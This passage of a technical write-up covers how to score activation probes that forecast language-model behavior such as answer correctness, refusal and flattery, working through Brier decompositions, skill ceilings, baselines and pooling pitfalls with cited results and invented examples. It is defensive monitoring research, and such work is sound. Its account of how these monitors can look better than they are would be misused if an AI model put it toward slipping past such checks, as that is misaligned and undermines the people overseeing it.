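Gneiting and colleagues also conjectured that, among calibrated forecasters who give probability distributions, the sharpest is the one who always gives the true distribution. They left open what kind of calibration this required but showed that some weaker kinds were not enough. As Pohle (2020) recounts in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, Tsyplakov proved this conjecture in 2011 for the kind of calibration that reliability diagrams check. Pohle's own version also covers miscalibrated forecasts, which matters here because real probes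 are rarely calibrated perfectly. In this version, getting the best expected score amounts to reducing miscalibration and increasing resolution together.

### Sharpness, resolution and discrimination

Unlike sharpness, resolution depends on the outcomes. To compute it, an evaluator groups the cases by forecast, finds how often the behavior occurs in each group, and takes the variance of those frequencies across all cases. Discrimination is the quality of the ranking, which AUROC measures. Five invented forecasters for the running example show how the three can disagree:

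| Forecasts for prompts with θ = 0, 0.5 and 1 | Average p(1 − p) | Resolution | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 | 0.016 | 0.12 | 0.92 | 0.286 |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1 for a random 30 percent of prompts, 0 for the rest | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.42 |

The random forecasts in the last row are as sharp as possible, but they contain no information about the behavior. The forecasts of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 are sharper than the perfect forecasts and have the same resolution, but they are badly calibrated.

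The reversed forecasts have full resolution because anyone who knew about the reversal could recover every behavior rate from them. Their AUROC is close to 0 because they rank the prompts backward. Pohle gives a similar example with continuous outcomes, in which a forecaster who reverses the sign of every forecast has the same resolution as a fully informed one but five times the squared error.

### Murphy's decomposition

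In 1973, Murphy showed that the Brier score combines miscalibration and resolution in a single equation. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives a short derivation that groups the cases by forecast. Here w_k is the share of cases that receive the forecast p_k, q_k is the frequency of the behavior among those cases, and c is its frequency among all cases.

Within one group, the expected squared error is

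q_k(1 − p_k)² + (1 − q_k)p_k² = (p_k − q_k)² + q_k(1 − q_k).

This is the same algebra that showed the Brier score to be strictly proper, with q_k in place of θ. Averaging over the groups gives

Brier = Σ w_k(p_k − q_k)² + Σ w_k q_k(1 − q_k).

The average of q_k is c, so the average of q_k² is c² plus the variance of q_k. Substituting this into the second sum turns it into c(1 − c) − Σ w_k(q_k − c)². The result is

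Brier = Σ w_k(p_k − q_k)² − Σ w_k(q_k − c)² + c(1 − c),

or miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty. Uncertainty is the score of a forecaster who always gives the base rate, and it doesn't depend on the probe.

For the example probe, the calculation is as follows:

| Forecast | Prompts | Frequency | Squared gap from forecast | Squared distance from 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 100 | 0.04 | 0.0001 | 0.0676 |
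| 0.35 | 60 | 0.40 | 0.0025 | 0.0100 |
| 0.90 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.0100 | 0.2500 |
| Average over the 200 prompts | | 0.30 | 0.0028 | 0.0868 |

The Brier score is therefore 0.0028 − 0.0868 + 0.21 = 0.126.

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, gets the same terms by comparing three scores, which here are 0.126 for the probe, 0.1232 for its perfectly recalibrated version, and 0.21 for the constant base rate. Miscalibration is the probe's score minus the recalibrated score, and resolution is the base rate's score minus the recalibrated score.

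The same comparison works for other scores. The example probe's log score decomposes as 0.397 = 0.011 − 0.225 + 0.611. Bröcker's *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the decomposition to strictly proper scores for outcomes with any finite number of categories.

The choice of score can still determine which of two calibrated forecasters looks better. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) constructs two perfectly calibrated sequences of forecasts that the Brier score and another proper score rank differently. When two probes are both well calibrated, the choice between them may therefore depend on which forecasts the developer acts on.

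### The terms for a real probe

Xi and colleagues published the decomposition for the probe that forecasts whether Qwen3-14B's answers will be correct. The last column of this table divides resolution by uncertainty, as Pohle suggests, to give the share of the outcome variance that the forecasts explain:

| Questions | Brier score | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
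| TriviaQA | 0.081 | 0.001 | 0.116 | 0.197 | 59% |
| EntityQuestions | 0.097 | 0.000 | 0.098 | 0.196 | 50% |
| NQ-open | 0.177 | 0.009 | 0.077 | 0.246 | 31% |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 0.076 | 0.019 | 0.004 | 0.061 | 7% |

The probe has its best Brier score on SimpleQA-Verified, where its forecasts are the least informative. The model answers so few of these questions correctly that a constant forecast of the base rate would score 0.061, better than the probe's 0.076. This problem doesn't show in the probe's AUROC, which is 0.70 on this set. Even perfect recalibration would only lower the probe's Brier score to about 0.057.

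### Errors from bins and small samples

The decomposition is exact when all the cases in a group have the same forecast, but a linear probe rarely gives two different prompts the same probability. If all 200 prompts have different forecasts and one outcome each, every group contains a single prompt, so its observed frequency is 0 or 1. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that the miscalibration term then equals the Brier score and the resolution term equals the uncertainty term, however good the probe is.

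Binning the forecasts avoids this, but the three terms then describe a rounded probe that gives every case in a bin the bin's average forecast. The original probe's Brier score equals the rounded probe's score plus the variance of the forecasts within bins, minus twice their covariance with the outcomes within bins. Xi and colleagues used ten bins and found that the three terms combined matched their probe's Brier score to within 0.001. For the model's stated confidence, which varied more within bins, the combined terms differed from its Brier score by 0.003 to 0.006. Isotonic regression is an alternative to fixed bins.

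The usual estimates are also biased in small samples. Ferro and Fricker (2012) showed that they overstate miscalibration and understate uncertainty, and can err in either direction on resolution. As with the ECE, chance gaps between forecasts and observed frequencies count as miscalibration, and chance differences between groups count as resolution.

With one rollout for each of the 200 example prompts, the miscalibration estimate would average 0.0050 instead of 0.0028, resolution about 0.088 instead of 0.087, and uncertainty 0.209 instead of 0.210. Ten rollouts per prompt would lower the miscalibration estimate to about 0.0036, which is still above the true value because the 200 prompts are only a sample of the population.

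An evaluator can remove most of this bias by subtracting the estimated noise in each bin's frequency from its squared gap, as with the squared calibration error. A similar correction raises uncertainty slightly. Resolution must then fall by the difference between the two changes so that the terms still add up to the Brier score. With one rollout per example prompt, miscalibration falls by about 0.002, uncertainty rises by about 0.001 and resolution falls by about 0.001. Ferro and Fricker proposed a new decomposition to reduce the bias, but proved that no decomposition can remove it entirely. For instance, the subtraction formula divides by the number of cases in the bin minus one, so it is undefined for a bin with a single case.

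### The skill ceiling

According to Pohle, forecasts can have low resolution because the forecaster uses the available information badly, lacks information, or is forecasting something largely unpredictable. In most fields, nobody knows the highest resolution a forecaster could reach, so a low value is hard to interpret. With a language model, researchers can measure the unpredictable part directly by rerunning the model from the same prefix.

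In the running example, the uncertainty of 0.21 is the variance of θ across prompts (0.12) plus the average variance within prompts (0.09). A forecast made from the prompt can reflect only the first. Each group's frequency q_k is the average θ of its prompts, and averages vary no more than the values that go into them, so resolution can't exceed 0.12.

The remaining variance of θ, 0.12 − 0.0868 = 0.0332, lies between prompts that have different behavior rates but receive the same forecast. The probe's Brier score then splits into three kinds of error:

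| Source of error | Amount | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws after the forecast | 0.0900 | Nothing, for a forecast from this prefix |
| Same forecast for prompts with different rates | 0.0332 | Extracting more information from the activations |
| Miscalibration | 0.0028 | Recalibration |
| Total | 0.1260 | |

The last two amounts add up to 0.036, the probe's mean squared distance from θ.

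The Brier skill score is the share of a baseline's error that a forecast removes. With the base rate as the baseline, the highest possible skill is

variance of θ / [c(1 − c)] = 0.12 / 0.21 = 0.57.

The example probe has a skill of 1 − 0.126/0.21 = 0.40, which is 70 percent of the maximum. Perfect recalibration would raise that share to only 72 percent, so a developer who wants a better probe should try other layers, more training data or a different kind of probe.

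A probe may not be able to reach the ceiling. The prefix, the model and the sampling settings determine θ, so anyone with enough computing power could estimate it closely by running the model many times. A linear probe that reads one layer may be unable to recover θ, and 70 percent could already be the best that kind of probe can do.

### Estimating the ceiling

An evaluator can estimate the variance within prompts by averaging ȳ(1 − ȳ) over the prompts and multiplying by K/(K − 1), where ȳ is the share of a prompt's K rollouts that show the behavior. Subtracting this estimate from the total uncertainty gives the variance of θ. With 200 prompts and 10 rollouts each, the estimated ceiling in the running example has a standard error of about 0.04.

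Using the variance of the observed shares directly would set the ceiling too high, because those shares also contain sampling noise. The ceiling would appear to be 0.61 instead of 0.57 with 10 rollouts per prompt, and 0.79 with two.

Judge error has the opposite effect if it is independent across rollouts, because it looks like random variation in the model. With the judge from the earlier examples (sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.98), the ceiling would appear to be 0.46. An evaluator who ignored judge error might conclude that the behavior is hard to predict, when much of the apparent randomness comes from the judge.

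The ceiling also depends on the prefix. As the model writes, the results of some of its random choices become text that the probe can read. Suppose that after the first sentence, half of the coin-toss rollouts have a behavior rate of 0.1 and the other half a rate of 0.9. The average variance within prefixes falls from 0.09 to about 0.032, and the ceiling rises from 0.57 to 0.85. A probe with a skill of 0.40 at that point would reach only 47 percent of the maximum. Comparing probes at different points in a response therefore requires new rollouts from each point.

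A probe that reads later text does not necessarily use it. The probe that Xi and colleagues trained reads activations after the model's reasoning, so it could in principle tell good attempts at a question from bad ones. On TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.95 over all responses but only 0.74 among responses to the same question. Over all four question sets, the within-question AUROC was 0.65.

They also used the probe to pick the best of 32 answers to each TriviaQA question. The chosen answer was correct 77.8 percent of the time, compared with 77.1 percent for a majority vote. At least one of the 32 answers was correct for 87.9 percent of the questions. Most of the probe's resolution evidently came from separating questions the model could answer from those it could not.

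### How many rollouts a probe replaces

A developer could estimate θ without a probe by running the model a few times and counting. The mean squared error of that estimate is the average variance within prompts divided by K, or 0.09/K in the running example. It equals the probe's squared error of 0.036 when

K = 0.09 / 0.036 = 2.5.

The probe is therefore as accurate as 2.5 rollouts per prompt, on average. If it reads only the prompt, it takes far less compute than one complete rollout.

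The average combines very different results across prompts. For the 128 prompts with a rate of 0 or 1, a single rollout gives the exact rate, while the probe is slightly wrong. For the 72 coin-toss prompts, the probe's mean squared error is 0.075 and a single rollout's is 0.25, so the probe is as accurate as the mean of about 3.3 rollouts.

A developer can also average the probe's forecast with K new rollouts. Because the noise in the rollouts is unrelated to the probe's error, the best weighted average has a mean squared error of 0.09/(K + 2.5). Adding the probe to ten rollouts lowers the error from 0.0090 to 0.0072.

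### A test on factual questions

An experiment by Xi and colleagues supplies the numbers for this calculation. They drew 20 responses to each of many TriviaQA training questions at a temperature of 1.5 and split each set of 20 in half. They estimated the model's success rate on each question from some of the responses in the first half, using either the share of correct answers or the mean of the probe's forecasts. They then compared each estimate with the share of correct answers in the second half and removed that half's sampling noise to get the root mean squared error about θ.

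The first two columns of numbers come from the paper's table. The last column, which is calculated from those results and does not appear in the paper, is the squared error of one rollout divided by the squared error of each estimate.

| Model and estimate | Responses used | Error | Rollouts replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, share correct | 1 | 0.239 | 1 |
| Qwen3-14B, probe | 1 | 0.229 | 1.1 |
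| Qwen3-14B, mean of probe readings | 10 | 0.187 | 1.6 |
| Ministral-3-8B, share correct | 1 | 0.260 | 1 |
| Ministral-3-8B, probe | 1 | 0.238 | 1.2 |
| Ministral-3-8B, mean of probe readings | 5 | 0.205 | 1.6 |

For Qwen3-14B, the share correct among ten responses had an error of 0.077, close to the 0.076 expected in theory from the error with one response. Using ten probe readings instead of one did not reduce the error nearly as much.

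A single reading is a harsh test for this probe, because each reading follows one sampled chain of reasoning and predicts the answer that comes next. If the reasoning had already determined the answer, even a perfect probe would output 0 or 1, and one reading would be as informative as one rollout. The mean of ten readings is a fairer test. For a perfect probe, that mean would be at least as informative as ten rollouts, but for this probe it was as informative as 1.6 rollouts.

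Xi and colleagues conclude that most of the probe's error is bias rather than noise, and a rough calculation supports this. If each reading's error has one part shared by all readings for the same question and one independent part, the two Qwen results imply a shared error of about 0.18. Even unlimited readings would then be only about as accurate as 1.7 rollouts. When applied to Ministral's errors with one and five readings, the same method predicts an error of 0.218 with two readings, close to the measured 0.219.

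Ten readings also require ten chains of reasoning, so they take nearly as much compute as ten complete responses. Their main advantage is that they don't require a grader, so a developer can still use the probe when nobody knows the answer to a question and correct responses can't be counted. The probe may also do worse on new questions than in this test, because its training data came from the same set of training questions as the test questions.

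The probe looks much better when measured against the skill ceiling. Its forecasts at this temperature averaged about 0.72. If the model's success rate was the same, the total uncertainty was about 0.20, of which 0.057 was variance within questions. The highest possible skill for a forecast about a question would then be 0.72. The mean of ten readings would have a skill of 0.54, about three quarters of that ceiling.

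The two measures differ so much because the model was fairly consistent on most questions. When variance within questions is small, even one or two rollouts provide a lot of information, so a probe must be very accurate to replace many of them.

The probe's forecasts were also less extreme than the observed success rates. For Qwen3-14B, the mean forecast was at least 0.95 on 41.6 percent of questions, but the model answered correctly at least 95 percent of the time on 57.5 percent of them. For Ministral-3-8B, the figures were 21.7 and 51.5 percent. Sampling noise may explain part of the gap, since a model with a true success rate of 0.90 on a question gets at least 19 of 20 answers right 39 percent of the time.

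Some compression is unavoidable in a calibrated probe that can't determine θ exactly. For such a probe,

variance of forecasts = variance of θ − mean squared error about θ,

so its forecasts must vary less than the true rates. Stretching them toward 0 and 1 would make them overconfident. But a developer who uses the forecasts to count the questions a model almost always answers correctly will count too few.

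## Choosing baselines and computing skill scores

Whether the example probe's Brier score of 0.126 is good depends on how well simpler methods do on the same prompts. Always forecasting the base rate scores 0.21, so the probe looks useful by comparison. But if a program that only counted words in the prompt scored 0.12, a developer would have no reason to read activations.

### The skill score

A skill score measures how much of a baseline's error the probe removes:

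skill = (baseline's score − probe's score) / (baseline's score − perfect score).

A perfect Brier or log score is 0, so the skill score formula reduces to 1 − (probe's score / baseline's score). In an example from EUMeTrain's *Skill Scores*, a training page for weather forecasters, a baseline temperature forecast is wrong by 2 degrees on average, so forecasts with a skill of 0.25 are wrong by 1.5 degrees on average.

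A skill of zero means that the probe and the baseline have the same average score, although they may make different mistakes. Skill can't exceed 1, but it has no lower limit. A negative skill means that the baseline was more accurate, but the probe may still have useful information. In the running example, forecasts of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 for the three kinds of prompt have a skill of −0.36 against the base rate, even though they rank the prompts perfectly. Recalibration would raise their skill to 0.57.

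Small positive skill scores are harder to interpret. For a calibrated probe, skill against the base rate equals the squared correlation between forecasts and outcomes, so a skill of 0.05 corresponds to a correlation of 0.22. That is weak if the behavior is predictable, but it may be nearly the best any probe could do if every prompt has a behavior rate close to 0.30.

In *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, Wheatcroft (2019) objects to skill scores partly for this reason. The formula compares forecasts with perfect foresight, which no forecaster can have when the outcome is partly random. Wheatcroft would prefer to divide by the improvement from the best possible probability forecast, but expects that nobody will ever know that forecast's score. For language models, we can use repeated rollouts to estimate that score, which is the skill ceiling of the previous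 section.

### Why the averages come first

An evaluator should average the probe's scores and the baseline's scores separately before dividing. Computing a ratio for each rollout and then averaging the ratios gives a misleading result. The base-rate forecast of 0.30 has a squared error of 0.49 when the behavior occurs and 0.09 when it doesn't, so dividing by these numbers gives errors on rollouts without the behavior more than five times the weight of errors on the others. For a prompt with θ = 0.5, the correct forecast of 0.5 would have an average skill of −0.64, while a forecast of 0.16 would have an average skill of 0.14. The average of ratios is therefore not a proper score, even though the Brier score is strictly proper.

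Even a ratio of averages is biased when the test set is small. Wheatcroft shows this with two forecasters who have independent, normally distributed errors of the same typical size. The true skill of one against the other is 0, but the expected skill over N forecasts is

1 − N/(N − 2) = −2/(N − 2),

which is −0.25 for 10 forecasts and −0.02 for 100. The bias arises because an unusually low baseline score changes the ratio more than an equally unusual high one. Averaging the skill from many small test sets doesn't remove it. The plain difference between the two average scores has no such bias, so Wheatcroft prefers to report that. Reporting both is easy, and the difference also shows the size of the improvement: a skill of 0.40 could mean a fall from 0.21 to 0.126 or from 0.010 to 0.006.

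### Which base rate?

The evaluator usually doesn't know the true base rate and estimates it from the test outcomes. This gives the baseline a small unfair advantage, because the estimate fits those outcomes better than the true rate does. The baseline's expected Brier score falls by the variance of the estimate. With 200 prompts and 10 rollouts each, the example probe's skill would appear to be 0.398 instead of 0.400. With 20 prompts it would be about 0.38. *Measuring forecast skill* (Hamill and Juras, 2006) recommends taking the base rate from a long independent record if one exists, and otherwise from cases that aren't being scored.

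The choice of baseline matters much more when the probe's training data had a different base rate from the test data. Xi and colleagues trained a probe on TriviaQA, where Qwen3-14B's accuracy was 73 percent. On SimpleQA-Verified, where its accuracy was 7 percent, the probe has a skill of 0.85 against a constant forecast of 0.73, but about −0.2 against a constant forecast of 0.07. The probe adjusted well to the much harder questions, but a developer who had graded a modest sample of the new answers would have done better by forecasting that sample's accuracy for every question.

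A badly chosen constant baseline can make an unskilled forecast look skilled. Suppose an evaluator trains the example probe on equal numbers of cases with and without the behavior and uses 0.5 as the baseline forecast. That baseline has a Brier score of 0.25, so the probe's skill rises to 0.50, and always forecasting the base rate of 0.30 gets a skill of 0.16. Hamill and Juras advise checking that base-rate forecasts get a skill of zero before scoring anything else.

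### Two islands

Even with a correct overall base rate, combining cases from different populations can make forecasts appear skillful when they aren't. Hamill and Juras demonstrate this with two imaginary islands. Each island's daily temperature is a random draw from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of α on the first island and −α on the second. No forecast can improve on the island's usual distribution, so each day's forecast consists of 100 random draws from it. The event to forecast is a temperature above zero.

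Skill should be zero, but measured skill is zero only when α = 0 and rises steadily as the islands' climates move apart. If α = 1, the event occurs on 84 percent of days on the first island and 16 percent on the second. A forecaster who always gives each island its usual frequency has a Brier score of about 0.13. The pooled baseline, which always forecasts the overall frequency of 50 percent, scores 0.25, so the forecaster's skill appears to be 0.47. This apparent skill and the forecaster's AUROC of 0.84 come entirely from knowing which island is which.

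Pooling also gives more weight to places where the event is less certain. In a second simulation, Hamill and Juras paired an island with worthless forecasts and an island with good ones. When the event was rare on both, the combined equitable threat score (a later name for the measure Gilbert proposed for Finley's tornado forecasts) was 0.19, about halfway between the two islands' scores. When the event became common on the island with good forecasts, the combined score rose to 0.50, close to that island's own 0.53. The other island's forecasts were still worthless, but they now contributed less than 2 percent of the hits.

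The effect is also large in real forecasts. Hamill and Juras scored 25 winters of rain forecasts across the United States. The equitable threat score was about 0.415 when they pooled all locations, but about 0.28 when they sorted locations into six groups by how often it rained, scored each group separately and averaged the results.

### A probe that only recognizes the dataset

Evaluations of behavior probes often mix datasets in the same way. Suppose that the 200 prompts in the running example consist of 100 harmful requests, with an average refusal rate of 0.55, and 100 ordinary requests, with an average rate of 0.05. The overall base rate is still 0.30. A second probe learns only to tell the two datasets apart and forecasts 0.55 or 0.05. Its Brier score is

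(0.55 × 0.45 + 0.05 × 0.95) / 2 = 0.1475,

so its skill against the overall base rate is 0.30, and its AUROC is 0.80. Within either dataset, it gives every prompt the same forecast, so its skill is 0 and its AUROC is 0.5.

The original probe also looks less impressive once the baseline uses a separate base rate for each dataset. Suppose its Brier score is 0.200 on the harmful requests and 0.052 on the ordinary ones, which average to 0.126:

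| Prompts | Baseline | Baseline's score | Probe's score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Overall base rate | 0.2100 | 0.126 | 0.40 |
| All | Each dataset's base rate | 0.1475 | 0.126 | 0.15 |
| Harmful | Own base rate | 0.2475 | 0.200 | 0.19 |
| Ordinary | Own base rate | 0.0475 | 0.052 | −0.09 |

Hamill and Juras describe two ways to combine the datasets. An evaluator can average the scores and then compute the skill, which gives 0.15, or compute the skill for each dataset and average those, which gives 0.05. The first method weights every unit of error equally, so the harmful requests have the most influence on the result. The second weights every dataset equally, so the average can be distorted by a dataset where the behavior is very rare, because its baseline score is tiny and small errors can produce a huge negative skill. With only a few datasets, it is better to report the skill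 for each one.

A probe that separates harmful requests from ordinary ones improves the forecasts, and so has skill, if the developer has no other way to tell them apart. But a simple text classifier could probably separate them too, and a developer who already knows each request's type gains nothing from a probe that identifies it.

### Ranking responses to the same question

A probe can also be scored separately on the rollouts of each prompt. In the running example, a probe that forecasts every prompt's exact behavior rate has an AUROC of 0.92 over all rollouts. Among rollouts of the same prompt, its AUROC is 0.5, because it gives them all the same forecast. This is not a flaw if the probe reads only the prompt.

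The probe that Xi and colleagues trained also reads the reasoning, but its AUROC on TriviaQA fell from 0.95 over all responses to 0.74 within questions. The within-question figure (95 percent interval 0.71 to 0.78) covers the 266 of 1,000 questions that Qwen3-14B answered correctly in some of its ten responses and incorrectly in others.

The probe therefore learned something from the reasoning, but ranking each response by how many of the ten gave the same answer did nearly as well, with a within-question AUROC of 0.71. For Ministral-3-8B, this count did better than the probe (0.77 against 0.72). The probe still takes much less compute, because it needs only one response instead of ten. On NQ-open, the probe's within-question AUROC was only 0.59 for both models, although its overall AUROC was above 0.8.

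### A ladder of baselines

The table lists common baselines, roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Baseline | What beating it shows |
|---|---|
| Overall base rate | The forecasts contain some information about the behavior |
| Base rate for each dataset or request type | The probe does more than identify the type |
| Persistence (the last observed behavior) | The probe does more than repeat what just happened |
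| Prompt length | The probe does more than separate long prompts from short ones |
| Word counts | The probe does more than respond to vocabulary |
| A model reading the same text | The probe uses information that this reader missed |
| The model's own stated forecast | The probe is more accurate than asking the model |
| A single rollout | The probe is more accurate than running the model once |

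The ranking of baselines can change from one task to the next, so an evaluator should compute several. Kortukov and colleagues compared their probes only with random forecasts and the data set's mean, so their results don't show whether the probes forecast better than a program that reads the same text.

When two methods have skill scores against the same base rate, the skill of one against the other is

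1 − (1 − skill of the probe) / (1 − skill of the other method).

If the probe's skill is 0.40 and a word-count model's is 0.30, the probe's skill against the word counts is only 0.14.

### Persistence

*Forecast verification* lists persistence, the assumption that conditions will not change, as a standard baseline for weather forecasts. The equivalent in a conversation is to forecast that the model will flatter the user in its next reply if it did in its last.

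A baseline that uses the model's previous reply to predict the next one is stronger when it gives probabilities. Suppose a model flatters the user in 65 percent of replies that follow a flattering one and in 15 percent of the others, so that 30 percent of all replies are flattering. Forecasting 1 after a flattering reply and 0 otherwise has a Brier score of 0.21, the same as always forecasting the base rate of 0.30. Forecasting 0.65 and 0.15 instead has a Brier score of 0.1575, which is a skill score of 0.25 relative to the base rate. A probe with a skill score of 0.20 in these conversations would be less accurate than this baseline.

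The best simple baseline also depends on how people use the forecast. In *Assessing the Skill of Yes/No Forecasts for Markov Observations*, Briggs and Ruppert define skill as improvement over the best naive prediction. They show that this prediction depends on both the base rate and how serious each kind of mistake is.

### Length and word counts

Lugoloobi and colleagues compared their probes with two baselines that used only the text of the question. The first was a regression on the number of words. The second used TF-IDF, which counts the words in a text and gives more weight to those that are rare in other texts. They tuned both baselines on the same validation data as the probes. The table shows part of their results, measured by AUROC:

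| Model | Task and event | Probe | Word counts | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Math, greedy answer correct | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Math, greedy answer correct | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | Math, majority of five correct | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Code, at least one of five correct | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Code, at least one of five correct | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
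| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Code, at least one of five correct | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.59 |

On mathematics, the probe beat the better of the two baselines by 0.06 to 0.20 AUROC in eight of nine combinations of model and setting. Lugoloobi and colleagues computed the AUROC separately for three sets of problems and averaged the results, so the probe could not improve its score by recognizing which set a problem came from. But one set, AIME-2025, has only 30 problems and counts as much in the average as another with 5,000. Ranking a few of those 30 correctly by chance could noticeably shift the average, which may explain why question length beat the probe in the remaining combination.

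The code results show why a high AUROC needs a baseline. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, the probe reached 0.91, but word counts alone reached 0.86. The model solved about 14 percent of the problems, which would be roughly 50 of the 341 in the test set, so each of these figures has a standard error of about 0.03. For the DeepSeek model, word counts did slightly better than the probe. Most of what the probe could forecast about success on these problems could also be forecast from their vocabulary, perhaps because the wording of a programming problem reveals where it came from and therefore how hard it is.

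For one set of competition questions, Lugoloobi and colleagues also had a stronger baseline, a difficulty rating based on the results of students who took the tests. The probe forecast GPT-OSS-20B's majority-vote success better than this rating did at all three levels of reasoning effort. The probe's skill therefore can't come only from detecting what people generally find difficult.

### A model reading the same text

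A much stronger test is to give a capable language model the same text and ask it for a forecast. Levy and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 a prompt, along with the full reasoning and final answer that OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model, produced in response. Both models then forecast how often OLMo would give the same answer if run again, and how much removing each part of the prompt would change its answer. Their forecasts were compared with those of a copy of OLMo retrained on thousands of examples with labels from repeated runs.

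For the effect of removing parts of the prompt, the Spearman correlation with the measured effect was 0.73 for the trained forecaster, 0.69 for Claude and 0.67 for GPT-5.4. For repeated answers, the difference was much larger. The table also includes a cheap baseline, the average log-probability that OLMo itself gave to the words of its answer:

| Test questions | Trained forecaster | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Answer's log-probability |
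|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three sets pooled | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| FEVEROUS (factual claims) | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| RuleTaker (logic puzzles) | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| TreeCut (math word problems) | 0.14 | −0.04 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

The trained forecaster's large lead in the pooled row comes mainly from the logic puzzles. On factual claims, Claude did slightly better than the forecaster, and the log-probability was not far behind. Pooling also made the log-probability look worse than it did on the factual claims, probably because its typical values differ between datasets. Mixing populations can therefore lower a score as well as raise it.

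Levy and colleagues conclude that the reasoning contains information about future behavior that ordinary reading does not reveal. Their comparisons suggest that training on labeled examples accounts for much of the difference. A forecaster trained on the prompt alone, without the reasoning or the answer, reached a correlation of 0.35 on repeated answers, higher than either frontier model given all three. A forecaster with OLMo's architecture but random starting weights reached 0.48. A text-reading model trained on the same labels would be a fairer baseline.

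One of their variants is close to an activation probe, because OLMo was left unchanged and only a small network was trained on its activations. It scored 0.48 on repeated answers, above both frontier readers, but only 0.25 on the effect of removing parts of the prompt, far below them.

The readers also have an advantage on unfamiliar tasks because they need no training data. When Levy and colleagues trained the forecaster on two of the datasets and tested it on the third, its correlations for repeated answers were 0.24 on FEVEROUS, 0.01 on RuleTaker and 0.12 on TreeCut. The better reader in the table has higher correlations on FEVEROUS and RuleTaker. A developer who needs forecasts for a new kind of request and has not yet collected any labels may do better to ask a frontier model.

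All of these results are correlations, which don't show whether the probabilities were too high or too low, so they don't measure skill against the base rate.

### The model's own forecast

Asking the model itself is cheap, but the answer may be a weak baseline. When Levy and colleagues asked OLMo to forecast its own repeated answers, the correlation was at most 0.16. The stated confidence that Xi and colleagues collected was even less useful as a probability. Their published scores give the following approximate skills against each question set's own base rate:

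| Questions | Qwen3-14B, probe | Qwen3-14B, stated confidence | Ministral-3-8B, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| EntityQuestions | 0.5 | −1.3 | 0.4 |
| NQ-open | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0.2 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | −0.2 | −7.6 | −1.2 |

On three of the four sets, Qwen's stated confidence was much worse than the base rate, so beating the stated confidence is weak evidence that a probe is good. A recalibrated version is a better baseline. On TriviaQA, isotonic regression lowered the Brier score of the stated confidence from 0.184 to 0.128. The probe scored 0.081, which gives it a skill score of 0.37 against the recalibrated confidence.

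Xi and colleagues also trained a logistic regression on simple features: the length of the reasoning, the stated confidence, the number of hesitations, and the probability of the answer's tokens. It also scored 0.128 on TriviaQA. On the other three sets, it averaged 0.285, worse than the 0.168 from forecasting their base rates, while the probe averaged 0.117. The activations seem to have had an advantage over the simple features on these sets, because their relation to correctness changed less from one set of questions to another.

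### A single rollout

A developer can also run the model once and use the outcome, 0 or 1, as the forecast for the next rollout. The Brier score of this baseline is the share of rollout pairs with different outcomes, which is 0.18 in the running example. The probe's skill score against this baseline is 0.30.

But forecasting 0 or 1 from one rollout is too extreme. Among prompts whose first rollout shows the behavior, the average behavior rate is E[θ²]/E[θ] = 0.21/0.30 = 0.70. Among the others, it is (0.30 − 0.21)/0.70 = 0.13. Forecasting 0.70 for the first group and 0.13 for the second scores 0.141, which reduces the probe's skill against a single rollout to 0.11.

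With two rollouts, combined with the base rate in the same way, the score is about 0.123, slightly better than the probe's. In the previous section, the probe was as accurate as 2.5 rollouts for a developer who only counts outcomes, but a developer who also knows the base rate needs about 1.75 to match it. Replacing even one rollout may be very useful if the behavior is harmful or each run is expensive. For example, a rollout that would delete a customer's files is not an acceptable way to forecast that behavior.

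### Skill by lead time

Lead time is how far before the behavior the probe makes its forecast. Skill against the base rate usually rises as the lead time shrinks, because the text contains more and more of the model's choices. To see how much of this rise is forecasting, an evaluator can cut every response at a few fixed points and score the probe and a text reader at each one. The following numbers are invented:

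| Forecast made | Best possible score | Probe's score | Text reader's score | Probe's skill against base rate | Probe's skill against reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the end of the prompt | 0.090 | 0.126 | 0.158 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| After the first sentence | 0.032 | 0.095 | 0.105 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| After the model states its decision | 0 | 0.021 | 0.010 | 0.90 | −1.10 |

The probe seems to improve with each row when it is judged only against the base rate. Its advantage over the reader shrinks and then disappears, because the decision is already written down by the last row. If the evaluator pooled all three rows, the probe's skill against the base rate would be 0.62, which is higher than in either of the first two rows, the only ones where it makes a forecast.

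Kortukov and colleagues found a similar pattern. They trained some probes only on finished answers and others on every sentence. The probes trained only on finished answers forecast poorly early in the reasoning, came closer to the others toward the last third, and did about equally well on the final answer. Good performance on the final answer therefore can't show that a probe forecasts anything.

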